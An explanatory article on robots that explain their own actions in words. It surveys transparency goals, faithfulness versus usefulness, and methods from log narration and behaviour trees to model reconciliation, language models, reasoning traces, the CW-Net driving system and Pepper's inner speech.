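# Robots that explain themselves: spoken reasoning as a means of transparency, and its limits

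## What is a self-explaining robot, and what is it meant to achieve?

A self-explaining robot can account for its own behaviour in words while people are interacting with it. Roboticists want such machines because robots in homes and public places increasingly choose their own actions, and the people around them often cannot tell why they act as they do. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) give an example in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. A user asks a kitchen robot to collect the used cups from the table and load them into the dishwasher. The table is nearer, so the user expects the robot to start there, but it drives to the dishwasher and opens it first. It does this because it cannot open the dishwasher while holding anything, and it could clear up the user's confusion by explaining this in one sentence.

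Narration is a robot's account, in words, of what it is doing, will do or has done, and why. Its aim is transparency, the degree to which a person can tell what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. A robot can talk at length without helping its user understand any of this. Narration is also not always necessary, since a silent robot lawnmower is transparent enough for most purposes.

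Researchers define transparency differently. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) ties it mainly to what a robot does and how, from which a person can infer why, and reserves "explainability" for accounts that also state why. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, use transparency as an umbrella term covering both explainability and legibility, which is a movement's ability to show its purpose. The wider sense of transparency suits talking robots better, since the user in the kitchen doesn't know why the robot is acting as it is.

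### Saying what, saying why, and answering a question

"The door is shut and I can't open it with my hands full" explains the robot's action because it gives the circumstance that led to it. If the robot had said only "I am going to the dishwasher," it would have told the user what they could already see, and "I am loading the dishwasher" would only have repeated the order.

The puzzled user wants to know why the robot chose the dishwasher and not the table. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of how robots explain themselves, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) treat "Why did you do this instead of that?" as a harder kind of question than "What are you going to do?" or "How?". To answer it properly, the robot has to go back over its plan and work out what would have happened if it had chosen the other option. In this case, it would have reached a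 closed door with a cup in each hand.

A robot can choose the topic when it volunteers a remark, but when it answers questions it has to deal with whatever the person wants to know, which may lie well outside the task. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the example of someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell down. The robot would need more than a log of its past actions to answer.

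### When the robot speaks, and to whom

The kitchen robot could speak before it moves, announcing that it will open the dishwasher first because it needs its hands free. This keeps the user from being puzzled, but the designer has to work out in advance which actions will look odd, and a robot that announces everything becomes a nuisance. Wang and colleagues caution against annoying people with irrelevant explanations. The robot could also talk while it works, so that the user hears the reason as they see the movement, though this can distract a user who is busy chopping onions. Or it could wait until someone asks "why did you do that?" It would then explain only when someone wants an explanation, but the answer would come too late to change the action.

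A robot that explains an action in advance may have already decided what to do. If a separate program supplies the reason for that decision, the explanation is after the fact, even though the arm has yet to move. Other designs generate the words first and use them to choose the action.

A good explanation also depends on the listener. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (Stange, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) borrows a formula from the social sciences, that someone explains something to someone. The user who gave the order knows the goal and needs only the one missing fact about the door. A guest who wanders into the kitchen never heard the order and may not care about the cups, but needs to know whether the robot is about to roll backwards. Bystanders are easy to overlook when designing a robot because they never asked it for anything.

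Engineers and accident investigators want much more than the sentence that satisfies a user. An engineer wants to see that the robot registered the door as shut, which camera image produced that reading, and which step of the plan depended on it. An investigator wants the same information in a timestamped log from a recording, which would be useless to the user. Winfield and colleagues split the expert listeners further, into safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

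### What narration is supposed to achieve

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits usually claimed for robots that explain themselves: people will predict the robot better, trust it to the right degree, work better with it in a team, and think better of it. A better opinion of the robot serves the manufacturer at least as much as the user. For people who have to live or work beside the robot, the case for narration rests on prediction, repair, trust and responsibility.

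Prediction is the most modest of the four goals. A user who has heard the remark about full hands can guess that the robot will open the door first for plates as well as cups, and that it will go straight to the table if somebody has left the dishwasher open. This matters a lot for a frail person living with a care robot, because a machine that does nothing unexpected is less frightening to have in the house.

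Repair means getting a stuck robot going again. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot two ways to signal that something was in its path. Either its base pulsed a red light, much as it did for an internal error, or a small humanoid mounted on the base pointed and said, "The way is blocked. Please clear the obstacle in front of me." Anyone who hears the spoken request knows to move the obstacle, but a person who saw only the red light could not easily tell whether to do that or call a technician.

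Explanations should help users calibrate their trust, so that it is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. Developers often say they want explanations to increase trust, but that is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that if an explanation reveals that the robot made the right decision for the wrong reasons, the user ought to trust it less. For example, if a robot keeps clear of a hot stove but explains that it took the stove for a wall, its owner should watch it more closely from then on. An experimenter would be wrong to count the resulting drop in trust as a failure of the explanation.

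The last benefit is that people can hold a maker, owner or operator responsible for harm, though never the robot itself. An explanation helps if it lets them trace the harm to a misread sensor, a bad instruction or a design choice. Winfield and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. Speech alone does not provide that transparency because nobody can replay an unrecorded remark, which is why they consider the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder essential.

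Some of these benefits depend more than others on the explanation being true. An invented reason can still help people predict the robot's behaviour for a while if it happens to fit that behaviour. But it is useless for assigning responsibility, and harmful if a court believes it.

### What a body changes

A loan-scoring program can also explain itself, and the large field of explainable AI studies how. Robots, like self-driving cars, are embodied agents, systems that sense and act in a physical or simulated world. According to Marfil and colleagues, a data model's explanation usually covers a prediction, whereas a robot's covers a course of action in pursuit of a goal, in a space the robot shares with the listener.

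Physical actions such as crossing a kitchen can take several seconds, which gives a robot time to explain itself in a sentence and a user time to stop it if they object. Other situations change too quickly for this. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note that a general-purpose AI model takes seconds over each decision, while contact, slip and moving objects change within milliseconds. A robot that must compose its reasons before it moves may therefore be too late to stop a cup from falling. The problem has become more pressing because such models now do more than plan. Dong and colleagues report that in 2026 evaluations, two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, issued low-level commands directly to robots.

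Physical actions can also hurt people, and many of them are irreversible. Someone standing next to a moving robot arm can't take their time reading its reasons and then discard the result, as they could with a bad answer from a chatbot. A rough warning in time to stop the arm is therefore more useful than a perfect account of the injury, though investigators will still want that account.

Finally, people can see a robot's body, and they form a theory about what it is doing before it speaks. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) point out that people read a robot's movements as expressive whether or not the designers intended it. People can also misread them, for instance when a robot travels in one direction while handling an object off to the side. The paper uses a standard distinction in robotics: motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who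 knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out. The trip to the dishwasher was unpredictable in this sense, because the user knew the goal and expected something else.

A robot's narration has to supply what its movement leaves out, and it has to match that movement. If a robot announces a right turn while its body leans left, the person in its path has to decide quickly which to believe.

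### Are the words true, and do they help?

Suppose that the kitchen robot learned its job from recordings of people who happened to open the dishwasher first, and that it now copies this order even when the door is already open. A separate language program processes the scene and supplies the explanation about full hands. The explanation is sensible and satisfies the user, but it is false for this robot. On an ordinary evening the user cannot notice this, because the robot behaves just as it would if the explanation were true. If somebody left the dishwasher open, however, this robot would still drive to it first, whereas a robot that acted on the stated reason would go straight to the table.

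A robot's explanation is faithful to the degree that the reasons it states are the ones that actually produced the action. Wachowiak and colleagues state in their survey that neither users' impressions nor measures of performance can show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers have to test the robot itself. Language models make the problem worse because they are fluent. In their work on users' questions, Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's records may make up an answer.

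A faithful report can also be wrong about the world. A robot may say that the door is shut when it is open, because its camera misread the scene. If that error is why the robot went to the dishwasher, the report is still faithful, and it gives an engineer the information needed to find the fault.

The other question is whether hearing the explanation helps the listener. A faithful explanation can still fail to help if it lists everything the robot has registered about the kitchen when one fact would be enough, interrupts someone who is counting eggs, or comes when the user just wanted the cups loaded without conversation. Whether it helps can also depend on the measure, since an explanation that makes a person stop and check will prevent mistakes but lengthen the job.

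P7001's definition of transparency includes two requirements. The information must be honest and relevant to the causes of the robot's behaviour, and it must reach the stakeholder in a form that is meaningful to them. Evidence that a robot meets one requirement is not evidence that it meets the other, since users may like explanations that are false or not want to hear ones that are true.

### What a video study can measure

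Much of the evidence on whether narration helps comes from video studies, in which participants watch or read about a robot instead of working with one. In the dishwasher study, for example, participants saw a still picture of a kitchen and read a description of what the robot did. *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists the method's strengths as fast recruitment, a stimulus that is the same for everybody, and enough participants to detect small differences. A video study is enough to find out which of six explanations people prefer, or what they take a message to mean.

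Video studies cannot measure teamwork, because the viewer and the robot cannot hand each other things, wait for each other, get in each other's way or correct each other's mistakes. There is no shared task to time and there are no joint errors to count. The viewer also has no work of their own for the robot's talking to interrupt. Trust is hard to measure this way too, since ticking "6 out of 7" on a screen is very different from standing within reach of the arm. Schreiter and colleagues add that video tends to remove motor noise, the felt presence of the machine and the distractions of a real room. Viewers in their online survey could also replay a clip, which people cannot do when they meet a robot in a corridor.

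How much this matters depends on the study's design. Hauser and colleagues filmed a robot asking a person to open a door, from that person's viewpoint and at the entrance where they planned to run live trials. A live repetition with 26 people confirmed the online results from 385, but it involved only a single brief encounter and no joint work. Schreiter and colleagues showed the same robot messages to 100 people online and 139 visitors at a Munich museum, and the messages were harder to understand in person. The museum visitors only watched, in groups of up to 30, while an experimenter steered the robot by remote control, so the in-person study still did not show whether the messages would help anyone get a job done.

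## How does a robot turn its decisions into words?

The kitchen robot could produce its remark about its full hands from a record of its movements, from the plan it is following, or by comparing that plan with what its owner expects. A language model could also write the remark, and in some newer robots the network that controls the arm produces the words too. The owner can't tell these methods apart by listening because they can all produce much the same sentence, but they use different information and so go wrong in different ways.

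### Narrating a log

In the simplest method, the robot explains itself by reporting what happened. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) developed this method for mobile robots in *Verbalization*, because people who see a robot at the door can't tell which route it took. Their term "verbalization" means converting the robot's own experience into language. Veloso (2017) listed questions that people might ask such a robot, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?"

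A program that describes a robot's route starts from a log of positions and times. It matches the positions to a map with named corridors, rooms and landmarks, joins neighbouring points into stretches of the route, and fills in a sentence template for each stretch. The result might be "I went down the corridor past the kitchen, waited two minutes at the elevator and reached the office."

Three settings control the robot's account of a trip. Abstraction sets the vocabulary, from raw distances and angles to room names. Locality sets which part of the trip the account covers, so someone who asks about the elevator hears only about that part. Specificity sets the amount of detail. From the same log, a technician might get "I drove 21.4 metres, turned left and stood still for 118 seconds," while a visitor gets "I came up from the lobby."

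Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended the method from routes to kitchen work in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. This kitchen system asks users which parts of the plan interest them and then leaves out the rest, as Persiani and Hellström (2025) explain in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*.

A log shows what the robot did and when, but not what each action was for. If someone asks the robot why it is late, it can mention that it spent two minutes at the elevator, and the listener will take that as the reason, though the robot may have set out late. To answer properly, the program would have to compare the actual trip with the planned one.

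### Reading a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree records what each action is for. It is a branching task plan made up of goals, conditions and actions, which the robot checks from the top down. Suppose the top goal is to bring a cup to the sofa. The three subgoals below it are to find the cup, pick it up and carry it over. Below "pick up the cup" are two conditions (the cup is within reach, the gripper is empty) and one action, closing the gripper.

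If the cup is out of reach, that condition fails. The failure passes up to the condition's parent, "pick up the cup", and then to the goal at the top. An explaining program follows the same path and takes one phrase from each level: "I could not bring the cup because I could not pick it up: it was out of reach." The program would answer "What are you doing?" with the current action and "Why?" with the parent of that action.

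This method works on any behaviour tree only if all trees have the same layout. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Han and colleagues (2021) reorganised behaviour trees into a goal, subgoals, steps and single actions, and wrote sentence templates to fit. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) gave the same structure to a language model instead of using templates. In both versions, somebody has to give the nodes sensible names, because a name like "chk_grasp_3" makes a poor explanation.

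A program can also use the tree to work out what would have changed the outcome. The robot can then say, "Had the cup been 15 centimetres nearer, I would have picked it up." Marfil and colleagues place such counterfactual answers on the top rung of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. To give one, the robot has to estimate how likely one event would have been if something else had been different, given everything that did happen.

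In the example, the program takes the values from the moment of failure: the cup was 95 centimetres away, the arm reaches 80, and the gripper was empty. It changes the distance to 80, keeps the other values the same and runs the tree's logic again. If the pick-up now succeeds, the distance explains the failure. If the gripper had also been full, no single change would be enough, and the program would have to try changing two values at once. The program also needs a causal model, which describes which values depend on which. For instance, a nearer cup would look larger to the camera, so the robot might have recognised it sooner.

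*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), a system for explaining a home-assistance robot, adapts a causal method from behaviour trees to the robot's routine for asking people for help. The program builds the causal model automatically and fills in the pattern "Y occurred because X = x. If X = x*, Y* would have occurred instead." A language model then rewords the result for the user.

The same idea works for a single arm movement, which no behaviour tree describes in detail. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot tries to grasp a water tap that it cannot reach. To explain the failure, the program drops or relaxes the constraints on the movement in every combination and looks for the solvable version closest to the original. It reported that the robot would succeed if the speed limit were removed and the target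 were moved 0.15 metres. Three constraints give only eight combinations to solve, but each added constraint doubles the number.

Brandão and colleagues also found cases in which the true reason for a robot's path had nothing to do with its surroundings. In one simulation, a planner given ten seconds to search chose a path for the robot's arm, and a hypothetical user asked why the arm had not gone to the left of the table. The program ran the search again with more time and answered that the planner would have found the other path in 30 seconds. Few owners would expect that answer, but it is correct, and a program that checked only the kitchen would have missed it.

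A behaviour tree doesn't show why its designer arranged it as they did. Explanations based on the tree also repeat sensor errors, such as a misjudged distance to the cup, though programs that monitor a plan's assumptions as the robot works can catch some of these. If a neural network carries out one of the actions, the tree shows only whether the action succeeded.

### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued that explanations like these are a kind of soliloquy, because the robot gives its own reasons without considering what the listener already believes. They proposed model reconciliation, in which the robot explains a plan by correcting only the listener's beliefs that make the plan look wrong.

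The method needs two models. The robot's model, R, lists the actions that it can take, what each requires, what each changes and costs, and how things stand now. The listener's model, H, is the robot's estimate of what the listener believes about the same matters. A plan is optimal in a model if no plan that works there costs less. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections E, each replacing an item in H with the matching item from R, that makes the robot's plan optimal in the corrected model:

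cost of the plan in (H + E) = lowest possible cost in (H + E)

Suppose the kitchen robot stands 2 metres from the table and 4 metres from the dishwasher, and the table and dishwasher are 3 metres apart. It has two cups to load and can hold one in each hand. Plans are compared only by the distance travelled. The owner expects the robot to carry both cups from the table to the dishwasher, a trip of 2 + 3 = 5 metres. The robot instead goes to the dishwasher, opens it, fetches the cups from the table and returns, which makes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 metres. The owner can see the door is shut but assumes the robot can open it with its hands full, so in the owner's model the plan is twice as long as it needs to be.

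The models may differ on other points too, such as if the owner thinks the battery is full when it is at 40 per cent. Correcting that belief would still leave the 5-metre plan looking best, so the robot doesn't mention the battery. Correcting the belief about full hands rules out the 5-metre plan. The shortest alternative to the robot's 10-metre plan is then to carry over one cup, open the door with the free hand and go back for the other, which takes 11 metres. The robot's plan is now the shortest, so it only needs to say, "I can't open the door with my hands full."

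Someone in the next room who thinks the dishwasher is already open needs a fuller explanation. If the robot mentions only its full hands, this listener will still think the door is open. If it mentions only the shut door, they will assume the robot can open it while holding the cups. Either way, the 5-metre plan will still look best to them, so the robot has to mention both: "The door is shut and I can't open it with my hands full."

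A program can find the smallest set of corrections by trying them one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups, and making a new plan each time. If the models differ in ten ways, there are up to 1,024 combinations to try. The smallest explanation can also fail when the listener learns another fact. A listener who notices the worktop beside the dishwasher may ask why the robot doesn't put a cup down there, and the plan will look wrong again until the robot adds that the worktop is too high for its arm. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also defined a longer kind of explanation that no further true fact can overturn.

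The biggest difficulty is that the robot can't inspect its owner's beliefs. It has to estimate them, and if the estimate is wrong, it will correct a belief the owner doesn't hold. The method also assumes that people judge a plan by whether it is the most efficient one, but an owner may just want the robot to keep out of the cook's way.

Persiani and Hellström use a similar pair of models to decide what a robot should say first when someone asks about its plan. They measure how far the listener is from understanding the robot by the probability the listener's model assigns to the robot's real plan and beliefs. If a listener thinks four plans are equally likely and has nothing else to learn, the gap is two bits, because two yes-or-no answers would identify the plan. "I will navigate to the central corridor" fits all four plans, so it leaves the gap unchanged, while "I will grab a red circle"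 may close it completely. A false statement about the plan scores minus infinity.

They tested this on ten people, who read a simulated warehouse robot's plan on a screen one action at a time and guessed which of three goals it had. The plans averaged about nine actions. When the most informative came first, 85 per cent of guesses were correct after about two actions. Participants who read the plan backwards needed half of it to do as well, and those who read it in its natural order needed nearly all of it. The sample is tiny, and the result concerns what the robot was going to do, not why. Even so, it is a good reason for systems to stop narrating plans from the beginning, as most do now.

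### What the robot has to record

All of these methods fail if someone asks about something the robot never stored. To find out what people would ask, Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people short videos of household robots and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They collected 1,893 questions and sorted them into 12 categories.

Fewer than one in ten questions were "why" questions. The most common, at 21.4 per cent, were about details of the work, such as the temperature at which the robot had cooked the food. Another 12.6 per cent were about what else the robot could do, and 10.7 per cent were about how well the job had gone. People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts. Questions about details made up 36 per cent of those asked after a written report, but 16 per cent of those asked after a video. So an owner who comes home to a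 finished job will probably want more facts than someone who watched the robot do it.

Each category of question requires different data. To answer a question about the cooking temperature, the robot has to log settings as well as movements. If the owner asks whether any food has expired, it needs a record of things that had no part in its task, and Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that it might have to make extra trips to look. To say whether it can also wash the windows, it needs a list of its abilities or a model that predicts them. To say whether the job went well, it needs data on how such jobs usually go and what the owner expected.

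Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. Questions about possible problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", scored highest, averaging 4.01 out of 5, while why-questions averaged 3.58. The gap is modest, and participants were imagining what they would ask rather than dealing with a robot of their own. Still, to answer the questions they rated highest, a robot has to run its planner on a situation that hasn't occurred, because no record of the past contains the answer.

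### A language model that answers from the records

Nobody can write a template for every question users might ask, so many roboticists now use a language model to write the answers. The usual technique is retrieval. A program cuts the robot's logs into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model might then write, "I stopped in the hallway because a chair was blocking the way."

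Explanations can also draw on inputs other than logs. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, a system that uses a language model to narrate a robot's experience. According to Love and colleagues, RONAR combines the robot's plan and joint states with a scene description built from camera and depth images.

A language model can make things up even when it has records to draw on. If retrieval misses the line about the chair, the model may give a low battery as the cause, since that is a common reason for robots to stop. Too much material can also cause errors, as Love and colleagues found when they tested HEXAR on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio apartment.

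HEXAR has a separate explainer for each of five parts of the robot: planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help, and recommending a pizza. The explainers use different techniques. The navigation explainer gives a language model the filtered logs and a list of example failures, while the pizza explainer identifies the ingredient that most influenced the choice. When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or any skill failed. If so, it calls the explainer for the part that failed. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

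The researchers set up 20 situations, most of them involving a fault or an obstacle. They ran each with three versions of the instruction and asked three questions about each run, which made 180 test cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same information, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers.

| System | Named the true cause | Said something false | Named the cause and said nothing false | Average time |
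|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |
| One language model with all the data | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |

The merged version usually found the true cause but added a false one. In one case, the robot had not moved because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR gave only that cause, while the merged version also wrongly claimed that the robot's plan was faulty because it left out a trip to the kitchen to pick up the coffee. Most of these false causes came from the planning explainer, which tended to report a fault in the plan whenever it was consulted.

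HEXAR's weak point is its selector, though it chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book. When someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector mistakenly called the navigation explainer, which at least failed harmlessly by replying that it did not have enough information.

These figures come from one robot in one apartment. Three of the paper's authors graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they almost always agreed. But the team caused the faults itself and wrote explainers for the parts where they occurred, so HEXAR's 93 per cent applies to kinds of faults the team had foreseen. The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation and planning, and fell behind mainly on the more complicated routine of asking people for help. No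 users took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would find the answers useful.

Another way to limit invention is to let the language model reword facts but not look for them. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and their relations, from which a program can draw conclusions by logical rules. They recorded 18 runs in which a robot arm and one person inspected trays of metal computer-drive cases. For each run, the robot stored the time taken, the number of inspections, and a "cost", the number of times it had been unsure and left a case for the person.

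The program then compared every pair of the 18 runs, which gave 153 comparisons. For each of the three measures, it also found the narrowest range that held at least 68 per cent of the values, or 13 of the 18. It classed a run as typical if all three of its values fell within these ranges, and as atypical otherwise. A language model, instructed to shorten and simplify these facts without changing their meaning, produced sentences such as "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y."

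The rewording was needed because the ontology's own account, at the most detailed setting, averaged 1,789 words, or about 12 minutes of speech. The language model cut this to 132 words, which takes less than a minute to say. The model failed once, producing 941 words that were harder to read than the original. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to produce, which is too long for a conversation beside a moving robot arm.

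It is less certain whether the short versions stayed true. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured this by counting the words each version shared with the original, and the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But word counts ignore word order, so "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score the same as "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y." The method gives the language model true facts, but this test can't show that the short versions preserve them.

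### Writing the reasons before moving

In all the methods so far, something other than the explanation moves the robot. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, can write out its reasoning before it outputs a movement. It produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for what comes next, so the reasoning can affect the movement.

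Zawalski and colleagues (2024) called their version embodied chain of thought. Their model restates the task, writes a plan, names the current step and the direction to move, notes where the gripper and the objects are in the image, and then outputs the action. Its reasoning might include "The cup is to the left of the plate, so move left." The positions are meant to tie the reasoning to what the camera shows, since a general plan such as "pick up the cup, then put it in the sink" would be the same wherever the cup was.

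The network needs examples to learn how to put its reasons into words, but people who steer a robot by hand to record demonstrations don't write down their reasons. Zawalski and colleagues had other AI models add reasons to existing recordings, so the reasons in the training data were themselves after-the-fact explanations. The network learns which words go with which movements, but it doesn't necessarily learn to act on the words.

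Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) uses two models. One plans, looks things up and gives instructions in ordinary language. The other turns each instruction into movement and writes short pieces of reasoning between actions. An engineer can read both the instructions and the reasoning, and can often see at which stage a mistake occurred. Robot inner speech, which researchers have tried on the humanoid Pepper, also feeds a robot's sentences back into its next step, but the robot says them aloud.

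Much of the newest work of this kind is on driving, where models connect words to steering in different ways. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) points out that in most earlier driving models the reasoning was a by-product, which the controls did not use as a separate step. It proposes a large "Navigator" model that reasons about the scene and a small "Driver" model that turns this guidance into motion. *GridDriver* (2026) instead predicts the car's path and a verbal explanation together. The paper reports that changing the language influenced the planned path, but that the reasoning was not always consistent. Commercial descriptions tend to leave out this problem. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) says only that its Alpamayo model generates driving paths and explains its decisions.

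Writing also takes time. The driving model in *RAD-LAD* (2026) takes 43 milliseconds to make a decision without text and 102 milliseconds when it also writes ten tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. That still allows about ten decisions a second, which its developers consider fast enough for real-time use. But ten tokens are only enough for a short reason, such as "slowing for the pedestrian on the right". At the same rate, a 50-token explanation would take about a third of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 5 metres.

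### Forcing a car to decide by named concepts

A reasoning trace can influence the action, but the network doesn't have to follow it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose actions do have to follow its explanations, though this limits it to a very small vocabulary. Engineers at the self-driving company Motional and researchers at MIT built the system, which is called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net.

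Kenny and colleagues started with a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. At each moment, it proposes possible paths, turns each path and its surroundings into a long list of numbers, scores each list by how closely the path resembles human driving, and takes the path with the highest score. People can't interpret these lists, so the researchers replaced the scoring layer with a classifier that converts each list into values for named concepts such as "Close to cyclist" and "Approaching stopped vehicle". A new scoring layer then rates the paths from those values alone. The dashboard shows the values for the chosen path as percentages.

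The planner can therefore choose a path only through the concepts, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the company's own account of the work, contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which people can understand but may be inaccurate. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), the classifier learned from 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. In simulation, the car's performance changed by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

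On a private track, the test car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed a peak in "Approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with the same reading. The display had correctly reported the planner's reason for stopping, even though that reason was mistaken, so the engineers did not have to look for a fault in how the car handled cones.

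In a test with a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because the planner was choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to use that information. A separate emergency system was applying the brakes. CW-Net could show that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, but it couldn't explain why the car stopped, because it didn't cover the emergency system.

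Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the track tests to 9 of Motional's drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public, and asked them why the car had behaved as it did. After seeing the explanations, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others gave better answers. Because participants only watched recordings, the study measured understanding, not driving.

CW-Net's explanations are faithful in the sense that the displayed concept values determine the planner's path, but the labels on those values are much less reliable. When Kenny and colleagues tested the classifier on new scenes, it caught 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23 per cent of its positive readings were correct. A value labelled "Close to cyclist" may also respond to other things. Because the values are graded numbers rather than a plain yes or no, they can also carry information that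 the label doesn't mention.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it has access to | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrating a log | Recorded positions, actions and times | Gives no reason, or suggests one by the order of events |
| Behaviour tree | Goals, conditions and the step that failed | Repeats sensor errors; can't see inside a learned action |
| Model reconciliation | The robot's planning model and an estimate of the listener's | Corrects a belief that the listener doesn't hold |
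| Language model with records | The data that a program selects for it | Adds causes that the records don't contain |
| Reasoning trace | Camera images, the instruction and the text so far | Writes one thing and does another; delays the action |
| Named concepts (CW-Net) | The values by which the planner chooses a path | Misnames what it responds to; misses causes outside the planner |

The differences matter most for a robot like the one that learned by copying people to open the dishwasher first, and still goes to it first when the door is already open. A log narrator would report that the robot went to the dishwasher and then to the table, which is true but doesn't answer the owner's question. The robot would have no behaviour tree to read, because it learned the whole routine from recordings.

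Model reconciliation would do worse. If engineers attached a planning model to this robot, the program would find that on an ordinary evening, with the door shut, the robot takes the shortest possible route for a machine that needs a free hand. It would then explain that the robot chose the route because its hands were full. The method shows that a plan is good, but that is the robot's actual reason only if the robot used the same model to choose the plan. A language model would probably give the same false explanation, because it is the obvious one.

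If the robot used named concepts and "door shut" were among them, the owner could notice that its value was low on an evening when the door was open, yet the robot still drove to the dishwasher first. A reasoning trace might show the same thing. But the trace might also include "the door is shut" only because those words accompanied that movement in training, so engineers would have to change the text and see whether the robot changed course.

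## What happened when Pepper was made to think aloud?

In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) tested robot inner speech on Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, by having it talk to itself aloud while it helped a person set a lunch table.

The idea comes from psychology. People often talk themselves through a difficult task, which psychologists think helps them control their behaviour and direct their attention. Chella, Pipitone and colleagues had already outlined a program that would let a robot do something similar in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020).

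### How the loop works

Pepper's self-talk runs on ACT-R, a software framework that cognitive scientists use to model human thought. The program has a memory of facts and sentences, and a set of rules that each fire under a particular condition. A speech recogniser picks keywords out of the user's request, and the program retrieves a matching sentence from memory for Pepper to say aloud. The program then registers that sentence much as it registered the user's words, which fires the next rule and retrieves another sentence. The loop ends when no rule triggers more speech.

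When the user says "Give me the napkin", for example, the keywords are "give" and "napkin". The program's memory includes the rule that the robot has to pick a thing up before giving it to anyone, so Pepper says, "I have to pick the napkin." It then asks itself, "Where is the napkin?" and answers, "I did not pick it before. I can pick it now!" Finally, it says that it is trying to pick up the napkin with its right arm.

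In this design the words affect what the robot does, because the program needs each sentence to trigger the next rule. But the program could pass the same sentences from its memory to its rules with the loudspeaker off, so saying them aloud only matters if it helps the listener.

Thinking aloud helped very little with a request this simple. Pepper took 29 seconds to start moving when it talked to itself and 5 seconds when it didn't. Either way, it succeeded and the user found its behaviour transparent. Pipitone and Chella accept that nobody needs the commentary in such a case.

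### "Place the napkin on the fork"

The researchers expected self-talk to help when something was wrong with the request. Pepper's memory contained the etiquette for an informal lunch, in which the napkin belongs on the plate and the fork to the left of the plate. When the user said, "Place the napkin on the fork," Pepper repeated the order to itself, "I have to place the napkin on the fork." It then asked, "What does the etiquette require?" Its memory contained no rule for placing a napkin on a fork, so it said, "The position contravenes the etiquette! It has to stay on the plate!"

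The next rule had Pepper ask the user, "Sorry, do you desire that?" The user replied, "Yes, I do," and the program raised the value it gave to carrying out the request. Pepper said that it preferred to follow the user's desire, and started the movement. All this took 67 seconds, including 56 spent on the conflict.

Without inner speech, the program detected the same clash with the etiquette but didn't reason further or ask anything. By default, Pepper either did nothing or put the napkin on the fork anyway. Pipitone and Chella counted the trial as a failure either way.

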